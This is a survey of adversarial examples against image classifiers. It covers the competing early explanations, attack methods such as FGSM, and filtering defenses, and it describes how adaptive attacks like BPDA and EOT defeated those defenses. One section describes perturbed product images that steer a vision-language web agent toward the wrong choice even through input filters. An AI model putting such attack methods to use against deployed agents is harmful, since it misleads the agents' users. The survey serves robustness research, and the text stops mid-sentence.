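# How early explanations of adversarial examples shaped the first defenses

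## Two explanations of adversarial examples and the defenses each suggested

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that causes a classifier to mislabel it. In most of this research, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images into categories. The perturbation is often too slight for a person to notice, so two photographs may look identical even though the network labels one a dog and the other a truck. Attacks on classifiers are older than the term. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by altering the text of the e-mails. In 2013, researchers discovered that deep networks, which had just taken the lead in image recognition, failed under far smaller changes.

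Between 2013 and 2015 there were two competing explanations of adversarial examples. According to the pocket explanation, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks creates low-probability regions that random sampling around an input rarely finds, and adversarial examples fill these regions. According to the linear explanation, adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to inputs with many dimensions, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. The pocket explanation suggested nudging inputs out of the pockets, while the linear explanation suggested using different units or a different way of training.

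### The findings of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Take an image x, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and pick a wrong label l. Then look for the shortest perturbation r such that the classifier assigns l to x + r and every pixel of x + r stays in the valid range. "Shortest" here means the ordinary Euclidean length of r. The exact answer is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum instead:

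c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network assigns the label l, and c sets how heavily the length of the perturbation r is penalized. They used an optimizer that respects the pixel limits (box-constrained L-BFGS) and searched for a value of c at which the label flipped. The resulting perturbation is short but not guaranteed to be the shortest.

The search succeeded on every sample tried. The tests covered small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, AlexNet (a convolutional network for photographs), and a network of about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For AlexNet, the typical change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

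Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a sigmoid network with two hidden layers to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than that of the adversarial perturbations, caused no errors on the training images in either of the two sigmoid networks tested.

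They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network is often misclassified by another. To test whether this depended on shared training data, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. Perturbations just large enough to make the first network misclassify every test image caused only 5.9% error in the third network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 without changing their direction, error rose to 98% in the second network and 43% in the third. Random noise of that size caused 2.7% error.

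Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for their transfer between networks. A perturbation that exploited an accident of one training run should be harmless to a network with a different architecture, starting weights and training data. Transfer also matters in practice, because an attacker who cannot inspect a model can build a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

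### The pocket explanation

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could generalize well to new images and yet misclassify a version of each one that looked the same. Their explanation was brief. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input is unlikely to hit. In the closing discussion, they suggested that the set of such examples might have extremely low probability, and so rarely appear in a test set, yet be dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They called this a possible explanation and said they had no deep understanding of how often such examples occur.

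Tanay and Griffin (2016) worked out the analogy in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their example is a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so every test case has an adversarial example next to it. Perfect test performance can therefore coexist with universal vulnerability. The construction doesn't explain why a network trained by gradient descent would learn such a strange rule, and Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the 2013 work offered an analogy but no mechanism, beyond a suggestion that high nonlinearity makes the pockets possible.

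Much of what is now called the pocket explanation comes from its critics, who needed a definite position to argue against. One example is the emphasis on extreme nonlinearity. Szegedy and colleagues did describe a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, but their tables include linear classifiers with no hidden layer. Perturbations of 0.062 fooled those classifiers, about the same size as the 0.058 that fooled a deeper network, so nonlinearity cannot explain why the linear classifiers were vulnerable.

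### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the linear case. (Goodfellow had been among the authors of the 2013 paper, and Szegedy signed both, so the rival explanations came from overlapping groups.) A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. Call the input x, the weights w and the perturbation η. The unit's activation on the perturbed input is

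w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the perturbation shifts the activation by w·η. Now give the attacker a perturbation budget, epsilon or ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The attacker gets the biggest shift by moving every pixel by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, which is to say η = ε·sign(w). If the input has n dimensions and the weights have average magnitude m, the activation moves by ε·m·n. The budget per pixel stays fixed while the shift grows with the number of pixels.

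An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If ε = 0.25 and every weight has magnitude 0.05, some positive and some negative, then changing each pixel by ε in the harmful direction contributes 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per pixel, or 9.8 in total. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, the contributions are just as large, but their signs are random and they mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35.

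The gap is large enough to change the predicted label. Suppose the activation starts at −4, which a logistic function converts to a 1.8% probability for the wrong class. The aligned perturbation raises the activation to 5.8 and the probability to 99.7%. Random noise that changes every pixel by the same amount raises the activation only to −3.65 and the probability to 2.5%, even when its effect is one standard deviation in the harmful direction.

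A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs come close. Rectified linear units, maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) and the gated units of LSTM networks all behave linearly over wide ranges, because linear behaviour makes training easier. Engineers also tune sigmoid networks to stay out of the flat parts of the sigmoid curve. If the network is nearly linear around an input, then so is its loss J, the quantity that training tries to lower, and for a small perturbation

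J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the same problem as before, with g in the place of w. The best perturbation within the budget is

η = ε·sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one backward pass through the network, where the search of 2013 needed an optimization for every image. For logistic regression on two classes the method is exact.

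On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 left the digits readable to people but raised a linear softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FGSM with ε = 0.1 raised a convolutional maxout network's error rate to 87.15%.

Goodfellow and colleagues counted FGSM's success as evidence for their linear explanation, because a single step based on the slope at the starting point should miss if the loss bends sharply within the budget. The inference is sound, but it establishes only that networks are linear enough for one step to work often. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and stays within the budget, does more damage than FGSM. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples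 requires solving exponential misalignment*, regard this as hard to square with the linear explanation, since the extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear surface.

Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument about dimension itself. The shift w·η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the activation w·x that it has to overcome, so their ratio stays the same as long as weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, trained linear classifiers on both versions, and found that the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible at the two sizes.

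Given this objection, high dimension cannot by itself explain why some classifiers fail under invisible changes, because it does not alone make a small perturbation large relative to the signal. It still explains rather well why random noise is harmless when chosen noise is not. In the example above, the figures are 9.8 for the aligned perturbation and 0.35 for the random one, a factor of 28, which is the square root of 784. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 input values, the same calculation gives a factor of about 388.

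### What follows from each explanation

The table compares the explanations. The radial basis function (RBF) units in it respond strongly only near a stored centre. A saturating unit's activation function has flat stretches, where small changes in input barely alter the output. Contractive penalties train a network to respond weakly to small changes around the training points.

| | Pocket explanation | Linear explanation |
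|---|---|---|
| Size of the misclassified regions | Small and scattered, though one lies near almost every input | Broad; any long enough step in roughly the right direction reaches one |
| Random noise around an input | Rarely lands in a pocket | Rarely changes the label, because its effects cancel |
| Transfer between models | Hard to explain; separately trained networks should have different pockets | Expected, because models for the same task learn similar weights |
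| More strongly nonlinear units | Should make matters worse, if nonlinearity creates the pockets | Should help, if the units stop responding strongly away from the data |
| Defenses that follow | Blur, add noise or denoise; detect the input as improbable; contractive penalties | Train on FGSM examples; use RBF or saturating units |

Tests with random noise, which first suggested pockets, cannot distinguish the two views. In the 784-pixel example, the inputs that the unit misclassifies fill the entire space on one side of a flat plane, rather than a small pocket. Yet from a starting activation of −4, coin-toss noise would have to deviate by more than eleven standard deviations to cross the plane. A region can therefore be enormous and still be very hard to hit at random from a given starting point. Tanay and Griffin made the same observation about any boundary that passes close to the data,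 since a random step in high dimension almost never points straight at it.

Transfer between models does separate the two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several highly nonlinear networks with capacity to spare should all mislabel the same strange points, often in the same way. They hypothesized that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data. To test this, they gave adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks both erred, they agreed 54.3% of the time. The comparison covers only a few models on one dataset, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

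The 2013 tables contain more evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled up their perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the original networks still misclassified every example. If the perturbed images had been in tiny pockets, pushing them further in the same direction should have moved many of them out the other side. Goodfellow and colleagues later traced a maxout network's outputs along the FGSM direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers.

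More recent measurements also favour large regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, report that the boundary stays close to an image along dozens of mutually perpendicular directions and in the space between them. They take this to contradict the idea of isolated pockets, but evidence against that explanation does not establish the other. Salvatore and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say the same in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them separately.

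### Small regions and off-manifold regions

Later accounts of adversarial examples often merge the claim that the misclassified regions are small with the claim that they lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains natural inputs. Most possible 784-pixel images, for example, look like static, and only a tiny share look like handwritten digits. The two claims are separate, because a region can be small and on the manifold, or large and off it.

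The distinction matters because different defenses depend on different claims. Adding noise to an input in the hope of moving it out of an adversarial region makes sense only if the region is small. Purification processes an input to remove a perturbation before classification, often by pulling the input back towards natural data. Pulling it back can work however large the region is, provided that the adversarial example lies off the manifold and the nearest natural input has the right label. A detector that flags unusual inputs also needs adversarial examples to lie off the manifold, but the size of the region doesn't matter.

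The linear explanation makes the off-manifold claim much more explicitly than the pocket explanation does. Szegedy and colleagues placed their pockets "in the manifold", apparently meaning the manifold that the network represents, which is not obviously the region where natural images lie. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on a very thin manifold around the training data, and that most of the rest of input space is made up of adversarial examples and "rubbish" inputs that belong to no class. To illustrate this, they fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

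So a researcher who fully accepted the linear explanation would have had as good a reason to build a purifier or a detector as one who accepted the pockets explanation. But Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the idea that models behave well on the data manifold and are brittle off it cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too.

### Which defenses came from which explanation

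In 2013, before the linear explanation appeared, Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. They also proposed penalizing an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. This timing does not support the usual short history, in which the pocket explanation led to preprocessing and smoothing, and the linear explanation then replaced it and brought adversarial training.

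The linear explanation led to FGSM, which made adversarial training fast enough for large experiments. The search used in 2013 had been too slow for them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a separate reason for expecting the training to work. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that stays constant around each training point and still separates the classes, which a shallow linear model cannot do. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function, so the procedure has to be changed to require it. This argument does not depend on the linear explanation and is also compatible with the pockets explanation.

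The motive is documented for a few defenses. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) applied the pocket explanation directly by adding noise and blur to inputs, hoping to move them out of the network's blind spots, which they had "initially assumed to be small and localized". Neither treatment brought the error on adversarial inputs near the error on clean ones, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large and locally continuous. They reached this conclusion in the same year that the linear explanation appeared.

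Their other two defenses fit the scheme less well. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial images back into the originals. They described this as a way to study the structure of the adversarial noise. They proposed their contractive penalty after abandoning the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The penalty was meant to keep the network's output nearly constant around the training points. It follows from Szegedy and colleagues' finding that deep networks lack the local smoothness assumed in other methods, a finding that holds whatever the size or shape of the misclassified regions.

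Goodfellow and colleagues explicitly tied RBF units to their linear explanation, because such a unit cannot be confident far from its centre and so lacks the linear behavior they blamed. The link is looser for saturating activations. They named the unsaturated working range of sigmoid networks as part of the problem, so a defense that drives units into saturation follows from their account, but their own search for resistant nonlinear models concentrated on quadratic and RBF units. Detectors and generative purifiers have the weakest link to an early explanation. They rely on the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and were connected to the pocket explanation only in retrospect.

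### Testing a defense

A defended classifier is evaluated on its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Robust accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the classifier, and most of all on what the attacker knows.

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients, as in both the 2013 search and FGSM. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and has to rely on transfer or repeated queries. An adaptive attacker has white-box access and also full knowledge of the defense, and designs the attack around it. If a defender places a denoiser in front of a classifier, a careless test takes adversarial examples made for the bare classifier and passes them through the denoiser, while an adaptive test attacks the denoiser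 and classifier as one network. Gu and Rigazio ran an adaptive test on their own autoencoder in 2014. The autoencoder had removed most of the original adversarial noise, but the combined network was fooled by new perturbations even smaller than those that had fooled the classifier alone.

Gradient masking is a subtler way for a test to go wrong, in which a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few values before classification. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient that reaches the input is zero, FGSM produces no perturbation, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, or attack a similar network that does not round and transfer the result. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore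 an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack that nobody has found yet may lower it.

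## Blurring, adding noise, quantizing and compressing the input

A defender can leave the network alone and slightly disturb every image before classifying it, to move inputs out of small pockets. An ordinary image should almost always keep its label. Such a filter takes little compute and works with any trained classifier. Researchers tried blur and noise first, then rounding, compression and smoothing. Most of these filters restored a good share of the lost accuracy until someone attacked the filter and the classifier together.

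### Blur and noise on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio ran the first test in 2014 on four small MNIST networks. They used a simplified version of the 2013 search to make adversarial examples for each network, and these examples raised the error rate to between 99.6% and 100%. They then blurred the examples with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and gave them to the same network.

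Blurring helped the convolutional network most. A blur kernel of size 11 cut its error on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8% but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%. With a kernel of size 5, its clean error was only 1.2%, but its adversarial error was 53.8%. With the size 11 kernel, the three fully connected networks had clean error between 11.3% and 16.6% and adversarial error above 62%.

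Gu and Rigazio also tested Gaussian noise, averaging the network's predictions over 20 runs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added at the input and the hidden layers, restored the correct label for a little over 35% of the convolutional network's adversarial examples, with a similarly small loss of accuracy on clean images. The network still misclassified most of the adversarial images, so they concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

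The inference is reasonable. In the 784-pixel example of a linear unit, the effect of coin-toss noise of the same size per pixel would have to be more than sixteen standard deviations from its mean to restore the right label after the adversarial perturbation. The images that did recover don't show that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The 2013 search looks for small perturbations, so it stops just past the boundary, where a slight curve in the boundary can be enough for noise to restore the label.

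Blur removes most of the perturbation itself, so its effect does not depend on the size of any pocket. If a perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, averaging the two cancels most of the change, while a pen stroke several pixels wide survives. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial noise lies mostly at high spatial frequencies, meaning it varies quickly from pixel to pixel. They also warned that an attacker can always backpropagate through a preprocessing step such as blur and find new adversarial examples.

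### Rounding, compression and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few values. Reducing a pixel between 0 and 1 to i bits means multiplying it by 2^i − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number, and dividing by 2^i − 1. With 3 bits there are eight possible values, spaced 1/7 apart. A pixel of 0.45 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If an attacker raises that pixel by 0.03, it still rounds to 3/7, so the rounding erases the perturbation. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, its rounded value goes from 3/7 to 4/7, so the rounding turns a change of 0.03 into one of about 0.14.

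On average the two effects cancel. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.03 pushes 21% of pixels over a rounding threshold, and each of them jumps by 1/7, for an average change of 0.03. A unit that sums over thousands of pixels therefore receives about the same total push as it would without rounding. Rounding works better when pixel values are far from any threshold. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so rounding them to 1 bit removes any perturbation smaller than about 0.5.

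JPEG compression rounds the strengths of frequencies instead of pixel values. The encoder separates brightness from colour and cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. The encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a fixed table and rounds the result. The numbers are larger for finer patterns, so many of those strengths round to zero. A lower quality setting makes all the numbers larger. Decoding reverses the steps but cannot recover what the rounding discarded.

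Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started from the off-manifold claim rather than the small-pockets one. They reasoned that because image datasets consist almost entirely of JPEG files, a perturbation probably takes an image out of the set of JPEG images, and compressing it again might bring it back. They used FGSM to attack OverFeat, a convolutional network, on the 1,000-class ImageNet validation set, then compressed the resulting images at JPEG quality 75. They did not design the attack to account for the compression.

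FGSM with a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy from 58% on the original photographs to 23%, and JPEG compression brought it back to 48%. With a budget of 5/255, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and with 10/255, from 9% to 17%. Dziugaite and colleagues judged JPEG compression far from a solution, since even the largest of these perturbations was barely visible.

They also ran a control that bears on the pocket explanation. They took the change that JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled it randomly among the pixels, and added the result to the adversarial image. Accuracy at the smallest budget fell from 23% to 7%. The shuffled change was as large as JPEG's but did harm, so JPEG must have helped by moving the image in a particular direction. If adversarial images lay in small pockets, either change should have moved them out.

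Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five filters on ImageNet. Three were simple: averaging predictions over 30 random crops, reducing images to 3 bits, and JPEG at quality 75. The other two rebuild the image. Total-variation minimization first drops half the pixels at random and then looks for the image z that minimizes

|M·(z − x)| + λ·TV(z)

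Here M selects the retained pixels of the input x, TV(z) is the total variation of z (the summed differences between neighbouring pixels), and λ sets how strongly the method favours smooth images. Speckle can add far more to the total variation than a sharp edge does. In a row of 224 pixels, a perturbation that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 adds 223 differences of 0.06, or about 13.4 in total, while one sharp edge from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6. The solution therefore keeps the edge and removes most of the speckle.

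Image quilting discards all of the attacker's pixels. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5 × 5-pixel patches from clean training images and rebuilt each input from the stored patches that resembled it most, sometimes choosing at random among the ten nearest.

They put the filters in front of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 76% accuracy on clean images, and tested them against FGSM and three stronger attacks. The attacker knew the network's weights but not that a filter existed. Cropping kept accuracy at 40–60%, and total variation and quilting kept it at 30–40%. When they retrained the network on filtered images but reused adversarial examples made for the old network, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. When they gave the attacker the retrained network, but still not the filter, accuracy with quilting was between 30.5% and 39.6%, depending on the attack. JPEG and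 bit-depth reduction were weak in that test.

Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variation to work even against a better-informed attacker, because both filters are hard to differentiate and make random choices. They considered a median filter a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used similar filters for a different purpose. They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers can exploit the surplus. They removed it by reducing bit depth, by median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and by non-local smoothing, which averages similar patches from across the image.

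Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and the squeezed one, then compares the predicted probabilities. If these differ by more than a chosen threshold, it rejects the input as adversarial. The method works only if squeezing changes the predictions for adversarial images but barely affects those for clean images.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy with a single squeezer and no detector, on 100 images per attack. The last two columns show optimization attacks by Carlini and Wagner that search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. One limits the largest change to any pixel, and the other limits the number of pixels changed.

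| Dataset and squeezer | Clean images | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Smallest per-pixel change | Fewest pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.3% | 92% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 93.1% | 21% | 29% | 69% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 89.3% | 38% | 56% | 84% | 88% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 68.0% | 5% | 4% | 66% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 65.4% | 22% | 28% | 75% | 85% |

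Rounding works against FGSM on black-and-white digits but hardly at all on photographs, as expected from the arithmetic above. It does much better against the attack that minimizes the per-pixel change, probably because that attack stops as soon as it fools the network, so a small disturbance undoes it. Rounding to 1 bit doesn't help when the attacker turns a few MNIST pixels from black to white, but a median filter handles such isolated pixels well.

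With several squeezers combined, the detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of around 5%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the squeezing. Xu and colleagues showed that a single squeezer is easy to defeat when the attacker does know. An image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but 1-bit rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Xu and colleagues expected the comparison with the original image to expose this trick. They argued that the detector makes attacks considerably harder for an informed attacker, but left a fuller test to future work.

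### Attacking through the filter

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, removed both of the obstacles on which Guo and colleagues had relied. They dealt with filters that have no usable derivative by Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Call the filter g and the classifier f. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the image x through the real filter and then through the classifier, and compute the loss.
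2. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier as far as the filtered image g(x).
3. Pretend that the filter returned its input unchanged, and use the gradient from step 2 as the gradient for x itself.
4. Move x a small step along that gradient, stay within the perturbation budget, and repeat.

The attack replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f evaluated at g(x). The substitution is justified because g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can ignore the filter when differentiating. The filter has to keep them close, since changing images a great deal would ruin clean accuracy. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

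A 3-bit filter rounds a pixel of 0.48 to 3/7, and its true derivative there is zero. An attacker using BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at 3/7 and applies it to the original pixel, as if the filter had left the pixel unchanged. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.48 in small steps. Once it passes 0.5, the filter's output jumps to 4/7, although the attacker has changed the pixel by only about 0.02. When a filter's output isn't close to its input, the attacker can instead use the gradient of any differentiable function that behaves roughly like the filter.

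For random filters they used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. When a defense crops or resizes each image at random, the gradient for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker's target is the average loss over all the random choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where t is a random transformation and E is the average over its possible values. So at each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean. If four draws give a pixel gradients of 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker who happened to see only the second would move the pixel the wrong way, while the mean of 0.2 points the right way.

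One of the defenses they attacked this way, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the filters of Guo and colleagues using EOT for cropping, BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both for total variation and quilting. Accuracy under the strongest of these defenses fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack also produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time, which is harder on ImageNet than producing just any wrong label. Athalye and colleagues said quilting might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it picks patches.

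Athalye and colleagues examined the filters as part of a survey of the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. These included thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a string of bits, and two purifiers built on generative models. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The remaining two of the nine defenses used adversarial training.

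They also listed five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Researchers soon took the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list can't serve as a conclusive test.

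BPDA does not measure how much of the original robustness came from masking and how much from the filter's effect on the image. This hardly matters for the simple filters, because they keep so little accuracy under attack, but it matters more for newer filters that change the image in more elaborate ways.

### Learned compression

A learned compressor is a neural network that encodes an image into few bits and decodes it again. Some are trained only to reproduce the original closely, and their output tends to be smooth or blurred. Others are also trained to produce realistic output, with the statistics of natural photographs. If the encoder discards the texture of leaves on a tree, a realistic decoder generates plausible leaves. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used compressors with adjustable realism to test whether realism helps against adaptive attacks.

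One compressor in their test, Hyperprior, is a clear example of gradient masking. With Hyperprior in front of a ResNet-50, accuracy was 78.7% on clean images and 78.8% under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. They then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients in the backward pass, which is BPDA with a learned substitute, and accuracy fell to 1.0%.

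Compressors that produce more realistic images resisted attacks better. With the same budget and the best adaptive attack for each defense, accuracy was 5.2% with JPEG, 16.3% with a compressor called CRDR at its low-realism setting, and 34.5% with CRDR at high realism. Realism also raised accuracy on clean images from 46% to 62%, which explains only part of the gap.

The advantage shrank as the attacks grew longer. On a smaller sample of 5,000 images, the high-realism version's accuracy was 36.1% after ten steps of PGD at 4/255 and 19.2% after 400 steps. At 16/255, with 400 steps, it was 1.3%. Räber and colleagues also placed the high-realism compressor in front of eleven leading classifiers that were already robust, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. They still see realism as a source of real robustness, because raising it did not make the loss surface rougher, whereas stronger masking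 would be expected to. Their evidence supports a modest gain for ordinary classifiers under small perturbation budgets, but it doesn't show how much further a stronger attack would lower accuracy.

### Filters in front of web agents

Simple filters have returned as a defense for AI agents that read a web page as an image and act on it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. The agent had to pick the product the user had asked for from a shop page showing five. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable.

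JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. On 60 attacked pages, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker knew the model but not the filter, and 8.3% when the attacker optimized through the filter with BPDA. With added Gaussian noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. A diffusion purifier, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, reached 57.5% under the adaptive attack. With 60 pages, the estimates are quite uncertain (the 95% interval for JPEG's 8.3% runs from 1.7% to 16.7%), but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

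An attacker can get most of this benefit without knowing the exact filter. In a second task, in which the agent's model answers questions about text in photographs, Lin and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and prepared perturbations to survive random JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. At JPEG quality 20, well below that range, accuracy was 66.9%. With perturbations prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, it fell to 57.1%, so part of the earlier accuracy came from the defender choosing a setting the attacker had not prepared for.

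Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that keeping even the type of filter secret does little to help. They optimized adversarial images through one diffusion purifier, then used them against other purifiers, including smoothing filters and JPEG, in front of the same classifier. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

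### High-frequency perturbations

The part of this work that has held up is the observation that attacks on an undefended image classifier often produce fine speckle, and that removing fine detail with a filter often undoes them. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gains from both formats mainly to the suppression of high frequencies.

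But attackers produce speckle because nothing in an undefended classifier discourages it, and their attacks can work without it. Lin and colleagues built some of their perturbations from low frequencies alone, and a purifier that uses the image itself to estimate how much noise to add barely reacted to them. Räber and colleagues found that perturbations optimized through a learned compressor gather along the edges of objects instead of covering the image evenly. Stronger filtering doesn't solve the problem. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images and light compression leaves too much of the perturbation.

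The arithmetic of the linear unit suggests why removing fine detail protects a classifier so little. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 input values and a filter blocks nine-tenths of the directions in which an attacker could change it. If the classifier weights the remaining 15,000 or so directions equally, a chosen perturbation still has about 123 times the effect of random noise, down from 388 times.

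## Denoising autoencoders placed in front of the classifier

A denoising autoencoder trained on handwritten digits can pull an altered digit back towards images that look like digits, whereas blur, rounding and JPEG compression treat every image the same way, whatever the classifier was trained on. This kind of purification relies on the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Gu and Rigazio tried it in 2014, alongside their blur and noise tests.

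### What a denoising autoencoder learns

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image r(x). Training lowers the reconstruction error |x − r(x)|². A network with enough units could reach zero error by copying its input, so designers make copying impossible or useless. One way is to make the code much smaller than the image. A denoising autoencoder instead receives a corrupted image and has to output the clean one, so training lowers the average of

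|x − r(x + noise)|²

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The best output under this loss is their average, weighted by how probable each of them is. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that for Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ, this average is approximately

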